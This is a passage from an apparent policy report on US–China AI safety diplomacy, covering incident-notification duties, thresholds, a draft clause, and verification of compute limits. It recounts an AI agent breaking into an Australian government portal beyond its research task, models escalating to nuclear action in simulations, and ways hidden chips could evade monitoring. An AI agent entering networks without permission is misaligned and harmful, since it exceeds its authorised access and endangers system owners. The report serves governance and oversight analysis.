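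An earlier and narrower commitment is better documented. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported in *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* that China's own account of the meeting repeated the point.

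The 2024 commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though some accounts make it sound broader. The newspaper article on the Beijing summit, for example, describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the quoted sentence, either country could still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order, and officers might have only minutes to question the AI's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council raised a similar concern about Bessent's agreement. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI because it speeds up decisions, and that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

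| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Forces covered | Nuclear only | All, if Bessent's account is right |
| What people must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decision, or only major operations |
| Evidence | Both governments' accounts | Bessent's interview |
| Means of checking | None | None |

### Has the dialogue met?

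The trade bodies that the leaders had endorsed in Washington started work sooner. The Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). No separate session of the AI dialogue was known to have been announced by then. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and on that reading both governments could say they had met their deadline.

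Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their time there between AI and trade, because the tariff cuts are unfinished and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, thinks farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips.

### Did the incidents produce the channel?

The July break-in cannot have started the process. The senior official's call for a channel, the leaders' agreement to talk and the choice of Bessent to lead all came before it. In May, the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong also proposed that the two countries exchange reports on safety incidents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The break-in does not appear in the Chinese list of outcomes or in the White House's sentence on the channel.

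Mythos is more clearly linked to the channel. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the dialogue it inherited from Biden, and officials attributed their change of position to the model's debut. That meets the test for a direct link and makes the channel a crisis-born agreement, though the evidence comes mainly from unnamed officials. Mythos was also an unusual kind of shock, because its capabilities alarmed governments before anyone had used it to cause a disaster.

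The break-in may still have influenced the channel's purpose. In May Bessent talked about non-state groups getting hold of powerful models, and by September the two sides were discussing AI systems that act without orders. Chinese delegates had dismissed that danger in Geneva, and it would have been much harder to dismiss after July. Before the Washington summit, a piece from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cited the Hugging Face case as a reason for sustained communication. But American officials had raised runaway AI in 2024, so they may only have returned to an old concern. Notes from the New York meeting would help settle this, particularly if they show He Lifeng or his staff referring to the break-in.

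Domestic politics and the summit calendar also played a part. The leaders planned four meetings in 2026 and needed results to announce at each. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, wrote in July that Trump's approach was a tactical move before the November midterm elections, according to Asia Times. That might explain why Trump wanted an agreement by September, but not why it included AI, which his administration had ignored in 2025.

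This history fits the pattern of the 1963 hotline fairly well. The idea had been around for more than two years when an alarming development made Washington take it up, and the two governments adopted the part that demanded least of them. They also had partial precedents in their existing military and presidential lines, which had often gone unanswered.

### A score of zero

| Question | AI incident channel | Reason |
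|---|---|---|
| Limits a capability? | No | Neither side has to restrict its models or chips |
| Requires inspection? | No | Each government would report on its own incidents |
| Discloses secrets? | Not yet | The two sides have not agreed on a duty to report |
| Costs much? | No | A line and some staff |
| Binds against exit? | No | There is no published treaty or notice period |
| Score | 0 | |

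The answer on disclosure would change if the two sides agreed that a government must report when one of its companies loses control of a system. The channel would then score 1, like the 1971 accidents agreement. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons also scores 0. Bessent's military agreement scores 0 because there is no text to assess, although a clear written rule that slowed down either army might count as a limit on a capability.

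Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Chen had predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", and the published text doesn't go even that far.

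Others question whether the line would work when needed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, recalls a call that the Chinese military did not connect and suggests that a hotline could also go unused in a politically sensitive AI incident. It also points to 2015, when Xi promised during a state visit that his government would not steal trade secrets through hacking. That promise was short-lived, partly because neither country trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. Intent would be just as hard to establish if an AI agent attacked a foreign network and the agent's government called the attack an accident.

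Analysts who value the channel also have modest expectations for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. McGuire also thinks dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. He and Sisson disagree mostly about what would follow. The Cold War record is not very encouraging, because the modest European rules of 1975 led to stronger ones only after a new leader in Moscow wanted them.

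Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A thorough accident report might reveal how a company tests its models or where its security is weak. The Hugging Face break-in would be a fairly safe case to begin with, since OpenAI and METR have already published reports on it and Washington would reveal little new information by sharing it.

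## Which modest AI measures could be drafted before the next crisis?

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 still has no published rules. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Three days later Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

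Officials could use this time to write rules before a worse incident. After Chernobyl, existing guidelines helped governments finish two conventions in five months. Well-prepared drafts that threatened a core advantage, such as the Baruch Plan, still went unsigned. The drafts most worth writing now are therefore probably those that would not slow either country's AI development. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less secretive without changing the balance of power. Seven measures of this kind have at least a partial model in an older agreement.

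### Who has proposed them?

The measure with the most support is a duty to notify the other side of serious incidents. Bessent has said that each government should be able to send prompt warnings about its own country's models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected notices mainly for incidents that cause grave physical damage or large economic losses, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Triolo's trigger would produce many more notices, because most intrusions don't cause that much harm.

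These notices need people to read them, so a second proposal is permanently staffed technical contact points. Triolo thinks each government would need dedicated technical staff, in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulatory body. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) suggests following the risk reduction centres of 1987, which operate around the clock, while avoiding their limitations. One weakness is that the centres mostly handled scheduled reports under other treaties, so their staff probably had little practice with sudden warnings.

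Governments could also use the teams that already respond to computer break-ins. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on Indian law, proposes that the UN's telecommunications agency, which helps countries set up such teams, extend this work to AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national team belongs to an international network and whether they have joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. Using existing teams would be quicker than opening a new centre, but their job is repairing computers rather than calming a rival. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the technical staff would need a rule for passing such warnings up.

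Human control of nuclear and major military decisions has the highest-ranking supporters. Biden and Xi affirmed the nuclear part in 2024, and Bessent says Trump and Xi extended it in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists further proposals, including a ban on AI interference with nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks.

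*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. As far as is publicly known, no army has given a language model authority over such decisions, so these studies show why a rule might matter, but not that one will be needed soon.

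The hard part is defining human control. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approves a hundred targets in one minute is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Inspectors couldn't determine whether humans were in control. INF Treaty inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test exists for AI systems.

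The other measures are less closely connected to existing proposals. For advance notice of tests, the nearest official idea is Bessent's plan to exchange good practices for testing models before release, under which each side would learn how the other tests models but not when. A notice could follow the 1988 agreement on missile launches, which let a navy identify the launch area only by the quarter of the ocean it was in. A government could announce a two-week window and a block of internet addresses without naming the company or the model. But this would work only for tests that are obviously risky. OpenAI's cyber evaluation in July 2026 would have qualified, but the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June was only researching medical spending. To cover that case, a company would have to announce almost every task it gives to an agent with internet access.

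Conduct rules for AI agents could borrow from the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. They might require an agent to stop when it reaches a login page or is blocked, never to alter files, and to leave a message identifying its operator. The related proposal for human control over consequential cyberattacks is much narrower. Both governments also enter foreign networks to spy, and neither will tell its spies to identify themselves. The rules could therefore bind only companies' agents, and a spy could pose as a company by leaving a message in its name.

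*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) partly supports a measure on help with investigation and clean-up. It classes some incidents as needing technical support or shared information, but not full international coordination. The obvious model is the 1986 nuclear assistance convention, which lets a country ask for help but obliges nobody to give it. A Chinese ministry would be unlikely to give American engineers access to its servers, so the help might amount to a list of the files an AI agent had accessed.

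The last measure is a shared vocabulary with a severity scale, which would make the others easier to write. The table shows what each of the seven would involve.

| Measure | Historical model | Trigger | Information disclosed | Cost | Advantage it might touch | Still to draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify serious incidents | Accidents agreement, 1971; early notification convention, 1986 | An AI system enters the other country's networks or does serious harm there | Time, place, what the system did | Low for governments; developers must search their logs | Secrecy about how well companies control their models | Threshold, deadline, developers' duties |
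| Staffed technical contact points | Risk reduction centres, 1987 | None; always open | Names and roles of staff | A small team on shifts | None | Host agency, languages, proof that a message is genuine |
| Advance notice of tests | Launch notices, 1988 | A planned test that could reach outside networks | Dates and internet addresses | Some delay to tests | Secrecy about when a new model is nearly ready | Which tests count |
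| Conduct rules for agents | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | An agent meets a barrier or enters a foreign system | Who operates the agent | Moderate: developers must build in the limits | Cyber espionage, unless the rules exempt it | When to stop, how to identify an operator |
| Help with investigation and clean-up | Assistance convention, 1986 | A request from the affected country | Logs and the method of entry | Staff time | Knowledge of how a model attacks | Who pays, who may see the logs |
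| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | Safeguards article of the 1971 agreement | A decision to use nuclear weapons or start a major operation | None | Possibly slower decisions | Speed of military command | "Major", and what a person must do |
| Shared vocabulary and severity scale | IAEA reporting guidelines, 1985 | None; used in every notice | None | A few meetings | None directly | Levels, examples, matching terms in both languages |

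Only the rules on human control and AI agents' conduct come close to limiting a core advantage, and compliance with both would be hard to check. Contact points and a shared vocabulary are the easiest to finish, but they would do little unless the parties were required to use them.

### What should count as an incident?

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Specialists haven't agreed on what counts as an AI incident either, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. AIAAIC, another project that tracks incidents, counts only events that become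 public. Its definition would be a poor basis for a duty to notify, because a company could avoid the duty by keeping an event secret.

Definitions written for the worst cases are also too narrow for everyday use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition is meant for planning against catastrophes, and the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't meet it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers three levels, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. A scale like this could cover small incidents, provided both governments rated the same incident at the same level.

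Gomez and colleagues tested how well thresholds work. They drew up eight criteria, using existing rules from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and applied them to ten AI incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents led to international coordination, two to a lesser alert and three to nothing. The sample was small and the team made the judgements itself, but the exercise exposed several weaknesses in current law that a US–China rule could avoid.

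The most important gap is that most laws require an incident to be reported only if it causes harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models, requires the theft of a model to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in nearly every case. But a developer often sees the dangerous event without seeing its consequences, which happen on other people's computers. The World Health Organization's rules deal with a similar problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose requiring reports of three events whether or not harm has occurred: help with making weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model, and loss of a developer's control over its system.

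Thresholds can also be too high or too vague. SB 53 sets some of its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules for banks are more practical. They classify incidents as major using criteria such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a duration of over 24 hours, and they require banks to add together incidents with the same cause. A US–China rule could copy this last requirement, so that ten small intrusions by the same model would lead to one notice of a serious incident.

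Some harms are poorly suited to notices. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm has no starting date and constantly crosses borders, so Gomez and colleagues warn that it would trigger an alert either permanently or never. They propose setting a normal level and reporting unusual changes. For two rivals, those reports are better left to a yearly meeting.

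Their choice to leave intent out of the criteria would not suit rivals either. They did so because investigators can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and because health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. But if Beijing found an American AI system in its networks, it would most want to know whether anyone had sent the system.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that governments need agreed definitions and better data before they can write useful triggers. Waiting for both could delay any duty on Washington and Beijing for years. One trigger, an AI system entering a computer network without permission, needs almost no agreed definitions, and the network's owner can often check its own records to see whether it happened.

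### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

The Australian case shows what such a trigger would have done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order the documents presented to parliament in November 2026. They describe an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models and was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by another agency, Services Australia. The break-in took place between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, which was 18 June in the United States.

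OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that the company's procedures had not been good enough.

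Whether China would have heard about the same intrusion depends on which threshold the two governments had chosen.

| Threshold | Would the intrusion have met it? |
|---|---|
| Serious physical or economic harm, as Chan expects | No. The agent read statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no sign that it saw patient records |
| SB 53's limits on deaths, injuries and damage | No |
| The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident | Probably not |
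| The eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Probably an alert, or full coordination if the assessors decided that OpenAI had lost control |
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent, as Triolo suggests | Yes |

The threshold of unauthorised access is the only one that clearly covers the case. A short clause based on it might read:

Two rival governments could draft an agreement to report AI intrusions to each other. Each would notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated by a company or person in its territory had entered a computer network in the other's territory without permission, even if it knew of no harm. Operations ordered by a government would be exempt. The notice would give the time of entry, the network, what the system did there, whether it might still have access, and a technical contact, and the sender would correct the notice as it learned more. Each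 government would require companies to report such events to it within 72 hours of finding evidence of them. If one government asked whether a company's AI system had caused an intrusion, the other would question the companies concerned and reply within 72 hours. Sending a notice would not be an admission of fault, and neither government could publish the other's notice within 30 days without consent.

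Article 1 of this clause applies to a system's operator, not its developer. Otherwise China would have to answer for every use of the models its companies release for anyone to download.

On 18 June nothing would have happened, because neither OpenAI nor the US government knew about the intrusion. The duty on OpenAI would have begun on 12 August at the latest, when it had documented the case. It would have had to tell Washington by 15 August, and Washington would have had to tell Beijing by 16 August. Most of the contents can be taken from the email that OpenAI later sent to Australia:

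> Between about 18:00 and 19:00 UTC on 18 June, an AI agent that an American company was running for research entered [name of portal]. Without using an account or password, it sent instructions through the public reporting page and made the server carry them out. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company has found no evidence that the agent saw personal records or passwords, deleted data or kept its access. No US government agency ordered this. The company is still checking its records. A technical officer is available at [number].

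OpenAI's real email did not include a denial that a government had ordered the activity, which Australia didn't need. In a notice to China, that denial would matter most. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Beijing might not believe the denial, but it could check the rest of the notice against the server's records. If the notice accurately described a small test file that Chinese technicians had not yet noticed, the denial would be somewhat more credible.

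The notice would have arrived 59 days after the intrusion instead of 84, a small improvement. About two-thirds of the actual delay came before 12 August, and a duty that begins when a company finds a problem cannot shorten that period. To shorten it, companies would have to monitor their agents as they work, or at least check the records of risky runs within days. If Chinese technicians had found the intrusion in July, they would have seen an American system inside a government server, and Washington could only have replied under Article 4 that the company was looking into it.

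The other delays were at the receiving end. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the incident "low" in impact. Albanese's office learned of it on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned the same day, after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. A notice to a Chinese ministry could easily have been held up similarly, as Norway's rocket warning was in Moscow in 1995. A staffed contact point would probably have saved Australia more time than a stricter deadline for the first email, although neither would have helped before August.

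### Would either government send the notice?

A notice reveals weaknesses, in this case mostly the receiver's. The receiver would learn how the agent had got in and could close the gap. The sender would reveal that one of its companies had missed an intrusion for almost eight weeks, which a foreign intelligence service might find useful. The sender would also give up the chance to use the gap itself. Some American intelligence officers would presumably rather not report a gap in a Chinese government server, and that may be the strongest reason to keep the deadline short.

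Theft of a model is a much harder case. Gomez and colleagues would have it reported immediately, which is probably right for safety. But if Beijing were notified that somebody had stolen a powerful American model, it might try to obtain the stolen copy. This is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off, and the clause avoids it by covering only entry into the other country's networks.

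Governments also fear that a rival will use a notice as propaganda. Australia is a US ally, yet its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare intrusion at the UN General Assembly and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the government". China could exploit an American admission much more. The 30-day rule in Article 5 would help a little, though there is no penalty for breaking it. The rule has some chance of working because the receiver may also want to keep the incident quiet. The Australian documents show that officials worried OpenAI would publish its account before they were ready, and the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

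Keeping quiet also risks bad publicity. The Soviet Union lost credibility after Chernobyl partly because Sweden detected the fallout first, and much of the criticism of OpenAI was about the delay. But this risk is smaller for intrusions than for fallout, because any country with a detector can detect radiation, while an agent that reads a few files and leaves may never be found. A government that expects to get away with silence therefore has little reason to write the notice.

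A government might also send a false notice blaming its own spying on a runaway agent. The clause would make that a violation, but it would be hard to prove, because server records can confirm what a system did but not who sent it. If one side sent several doubtful notices, the other would stop believing any of them, and the channel would do more harm than good in a real emergency.

Hoaxes and trivial notices could cause the opposite problem, that nobody takes the channel seriously. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia, said the agency's public inbox attracted hoaxes. An encrypted line between known officers would deal with these, much as the encoding tapes did for the 1963 hotline. The number of trivial notices would depend on the reporting threshold. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving, not including the Medicare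 case. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the clause would cover every company in both countries, so the total could be much higher. But the risk reduction centres handled thousands of routine messages, and such traffic may be useful because it gives staff on both sides practice before an urgent message arrives.

### Companies hold the information

The most serious objection to Article 3 of the clause is that AI companies are mostly private and hold nearly all the evidence of what their systems have done, whereas a nuclear reactor's owner usually answers to the government that must send the warning. Gomez and colleagues add that developers have the least incentive to report, which they see as a reason to make reporting compulsory. Triolo likewise thinks domestic reporting rules have to come first.

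The United States has no such federal rule, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper. Some states have passed laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to tell a regulator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacking to the government but has no regulatory powers. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million.

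China faces fewer political obstacles. Its internet regulator recently called on companies to monitor their models' behaviour and guard against loss of control. But according to Delo's commentary, responsibility is split among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack the necessary expertise. Many of the best specialists work at research institutes that have no power to demand a company's internal records. A Chinese office could therefore receive an American notice it is unable to judge, and the office responsible for reporting Chinese incidents might never learn of them.

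Existing laws elsewhere offer only partial models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed period. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after documenting the Medicare intrusion, and its lawyers could have argued that this was not undue delay for a company reviewing billions of runs. A deadline in hours would leave less room for that argument. The same study counts 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, only two of which concern reporting serious incidents.

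Washington and Beijing don't have to wait for complete laws, however. They could start with Articles 1, 2 and 5, which cover what a government already knows, and add Article 3 once each has a domestic rule. The first version would be weak, because a company could withhold incidents from its government. But OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion without any known legal duty, and a company might be more willing to tell its own government if a notice didn't count as an admission of fault. OpenAI's disclosure policy would also need to change. According to Tom's Hardware, the company puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", under which it publishes a first notice as soon as possible. This procedure covers informing the public and sets no deadline for informing the government whose network the agent entered.

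Australia's government wants to solve the problem by law, introducing a bill on AI safety standards before the end of 2026 and passing it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's report met none of these requirements. Australia can press a foreign company directly because the company wants to do business there. Beijing has much less influence over American AI companies, and Washington over most Chinese ones, so a warning from one rival to the other would probably have to come from a government.

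## Could a stronger AI agreement follow a larger crisis?

Incident notices and staffed contact points would not limit how powerful the United States and China could make their AI. Some researchers want governments to limit AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would score 5 on the five questions about depth.

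The deep agreements of 1987 and 1991 needed both willing leaders and an acceptable way to check compliance. An AI incident worse than any in 2026 might make leaders more willing, but building the means to check compliance would still take years.

### What would inspectors have to check?

Most draft AI agreements would limit computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is an early blueprint for chip registries and data-centre audits. Belfield pointed out that one to three companies control many steps in making these chips, while between six and 59 manufacturers make each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment.

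*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides monitoring into three tasks: watching what declared chips are doing, following new chips from the factory to the data centre, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two feasible, provided governments will shut down sites and factories that they cannot monitor.

Hidden chips are much harder to detect. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further research would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, because its cooling equipment is far too large for an ordinary building of that size. But 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A government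 might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 chips, although this would be difficult.

How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computation an agreement allows for training. Four drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, they would need 20 years to reach 10²⁵ and 2,000 years to reach 10²⁷.

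| Chips at the hidden site | Limit of 10²⁴ (MIRI) | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Real training runs would take longer, since large numbers of chips rarely work together so efficiently. But 1,000 hidden chips could still break the MIRI limit within weeks, and satellites would probably miss them. The limit of 10²⁷ operations would be far easier to verify, but it would allow training runs fifty times the size of GPT-4's.

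Limiting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well, which is even harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready for use.

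### Which checks would expose secrets?

The transparency–security trade-off would affect nearly every step. A list of data centres would show a rival how much computing power a country had and where to direct missiles or cyberattacks. Checks on training could reveal commercial methods. The MIRI treaty would allow medium-sized training runs only if they used approved techniques, so inspectors would have to learn which techniques a company was using. Checks on how people use finished models could expose the data of customers, including armed forces.

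Scher and colleagues propose letting sensitive sites rely more on automatic instruments and admit foreign inspectors less often. That would protect military work, but a rival would probably suspect those sites most.

AI also resembles the technologies that states have found hardest to limit, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor. Inspectors would need to tell whether chips were being used for training or for running a model without seeing a company's code or its customers' messages.

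### Instruments that reveal less

Researchers have had some success detecting forbidden AI training from a chip's electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector trained only on permitted work, such as answering users' requests, flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

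The sensor measures current, not the data on the chip, so it should reveal much less than an inspector would. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model, and his simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. The method can also fail without warning if the initial recording of permitted work is incomplete or the operator has tampered with it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would convert all the traffic into short digital fingerprints that nobody could use to reconstruct the contents, and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting country. The inspectors could later pick some fingerprints and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing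 it to the inspectors. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it. The operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to make sure it carried only fingerprints.

Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not detect chips at undeclared sites, and somebody would still have to search the building for hidden transmitters.

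| Method | What the inspecting country would learn | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring supply current | How a chip's use of electricity varies | Demonstrated on one chip |
| Fingerprinting traffic | Fingerprints and the results of spot checks | Designed but not built |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a computation was done as declared | Cost is the main obstacle |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | No working prototype secure enough for a treaty |

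The entry on cryptographic proofs comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which also considers secure areas inside chips. Secure areas are fast, but both countries would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and Beijing has little reason to trust Nvidia.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that secure chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. Until then, their treaty would rely on inspectors with continuous access to the chips, the arrangement rivals have most often refused.

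### What the drafts would require

Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would lead a council in which each had a veto. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100 chips (a set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI models. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

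Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign the treaty, so they sketch a possible path to it in six stages. In the first, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second would add secure lines between officials, advance notice of large training runs and a confidential yearly exchange of data-centre locations. Countries would negotiate limits and test inspections in the third stage and apply the treaty in the fourth. The last two cover safety research and, eventually, the careful development of superintelligence.

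The incident channel of September 2026 belongs roughly in the second stage. The next step, from exchanging information to accepting limits, is the hard one. In Europe, that step required a new leader in Moscow, even after the two sides had notified each other of military exercises for a decade.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke discusses how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties he surveyed, including START and the Washington Naval Treaty, set out conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved. He recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. Any country could leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about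 that long.

A five-year limit should be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, since a government would lose less by accepting slightly worse terms. But, as Finke recognises, companies expecting the limit to lapse could spend its last year preparing to race.

The third document is a public letter rather than a draft treaty. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August.

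The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for the means to slow AI if that became necessary. The letter contains no thresholds or inspection rules, which probably made it easier for employees of competing companies to sign.

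### What Washington and Beijing have said

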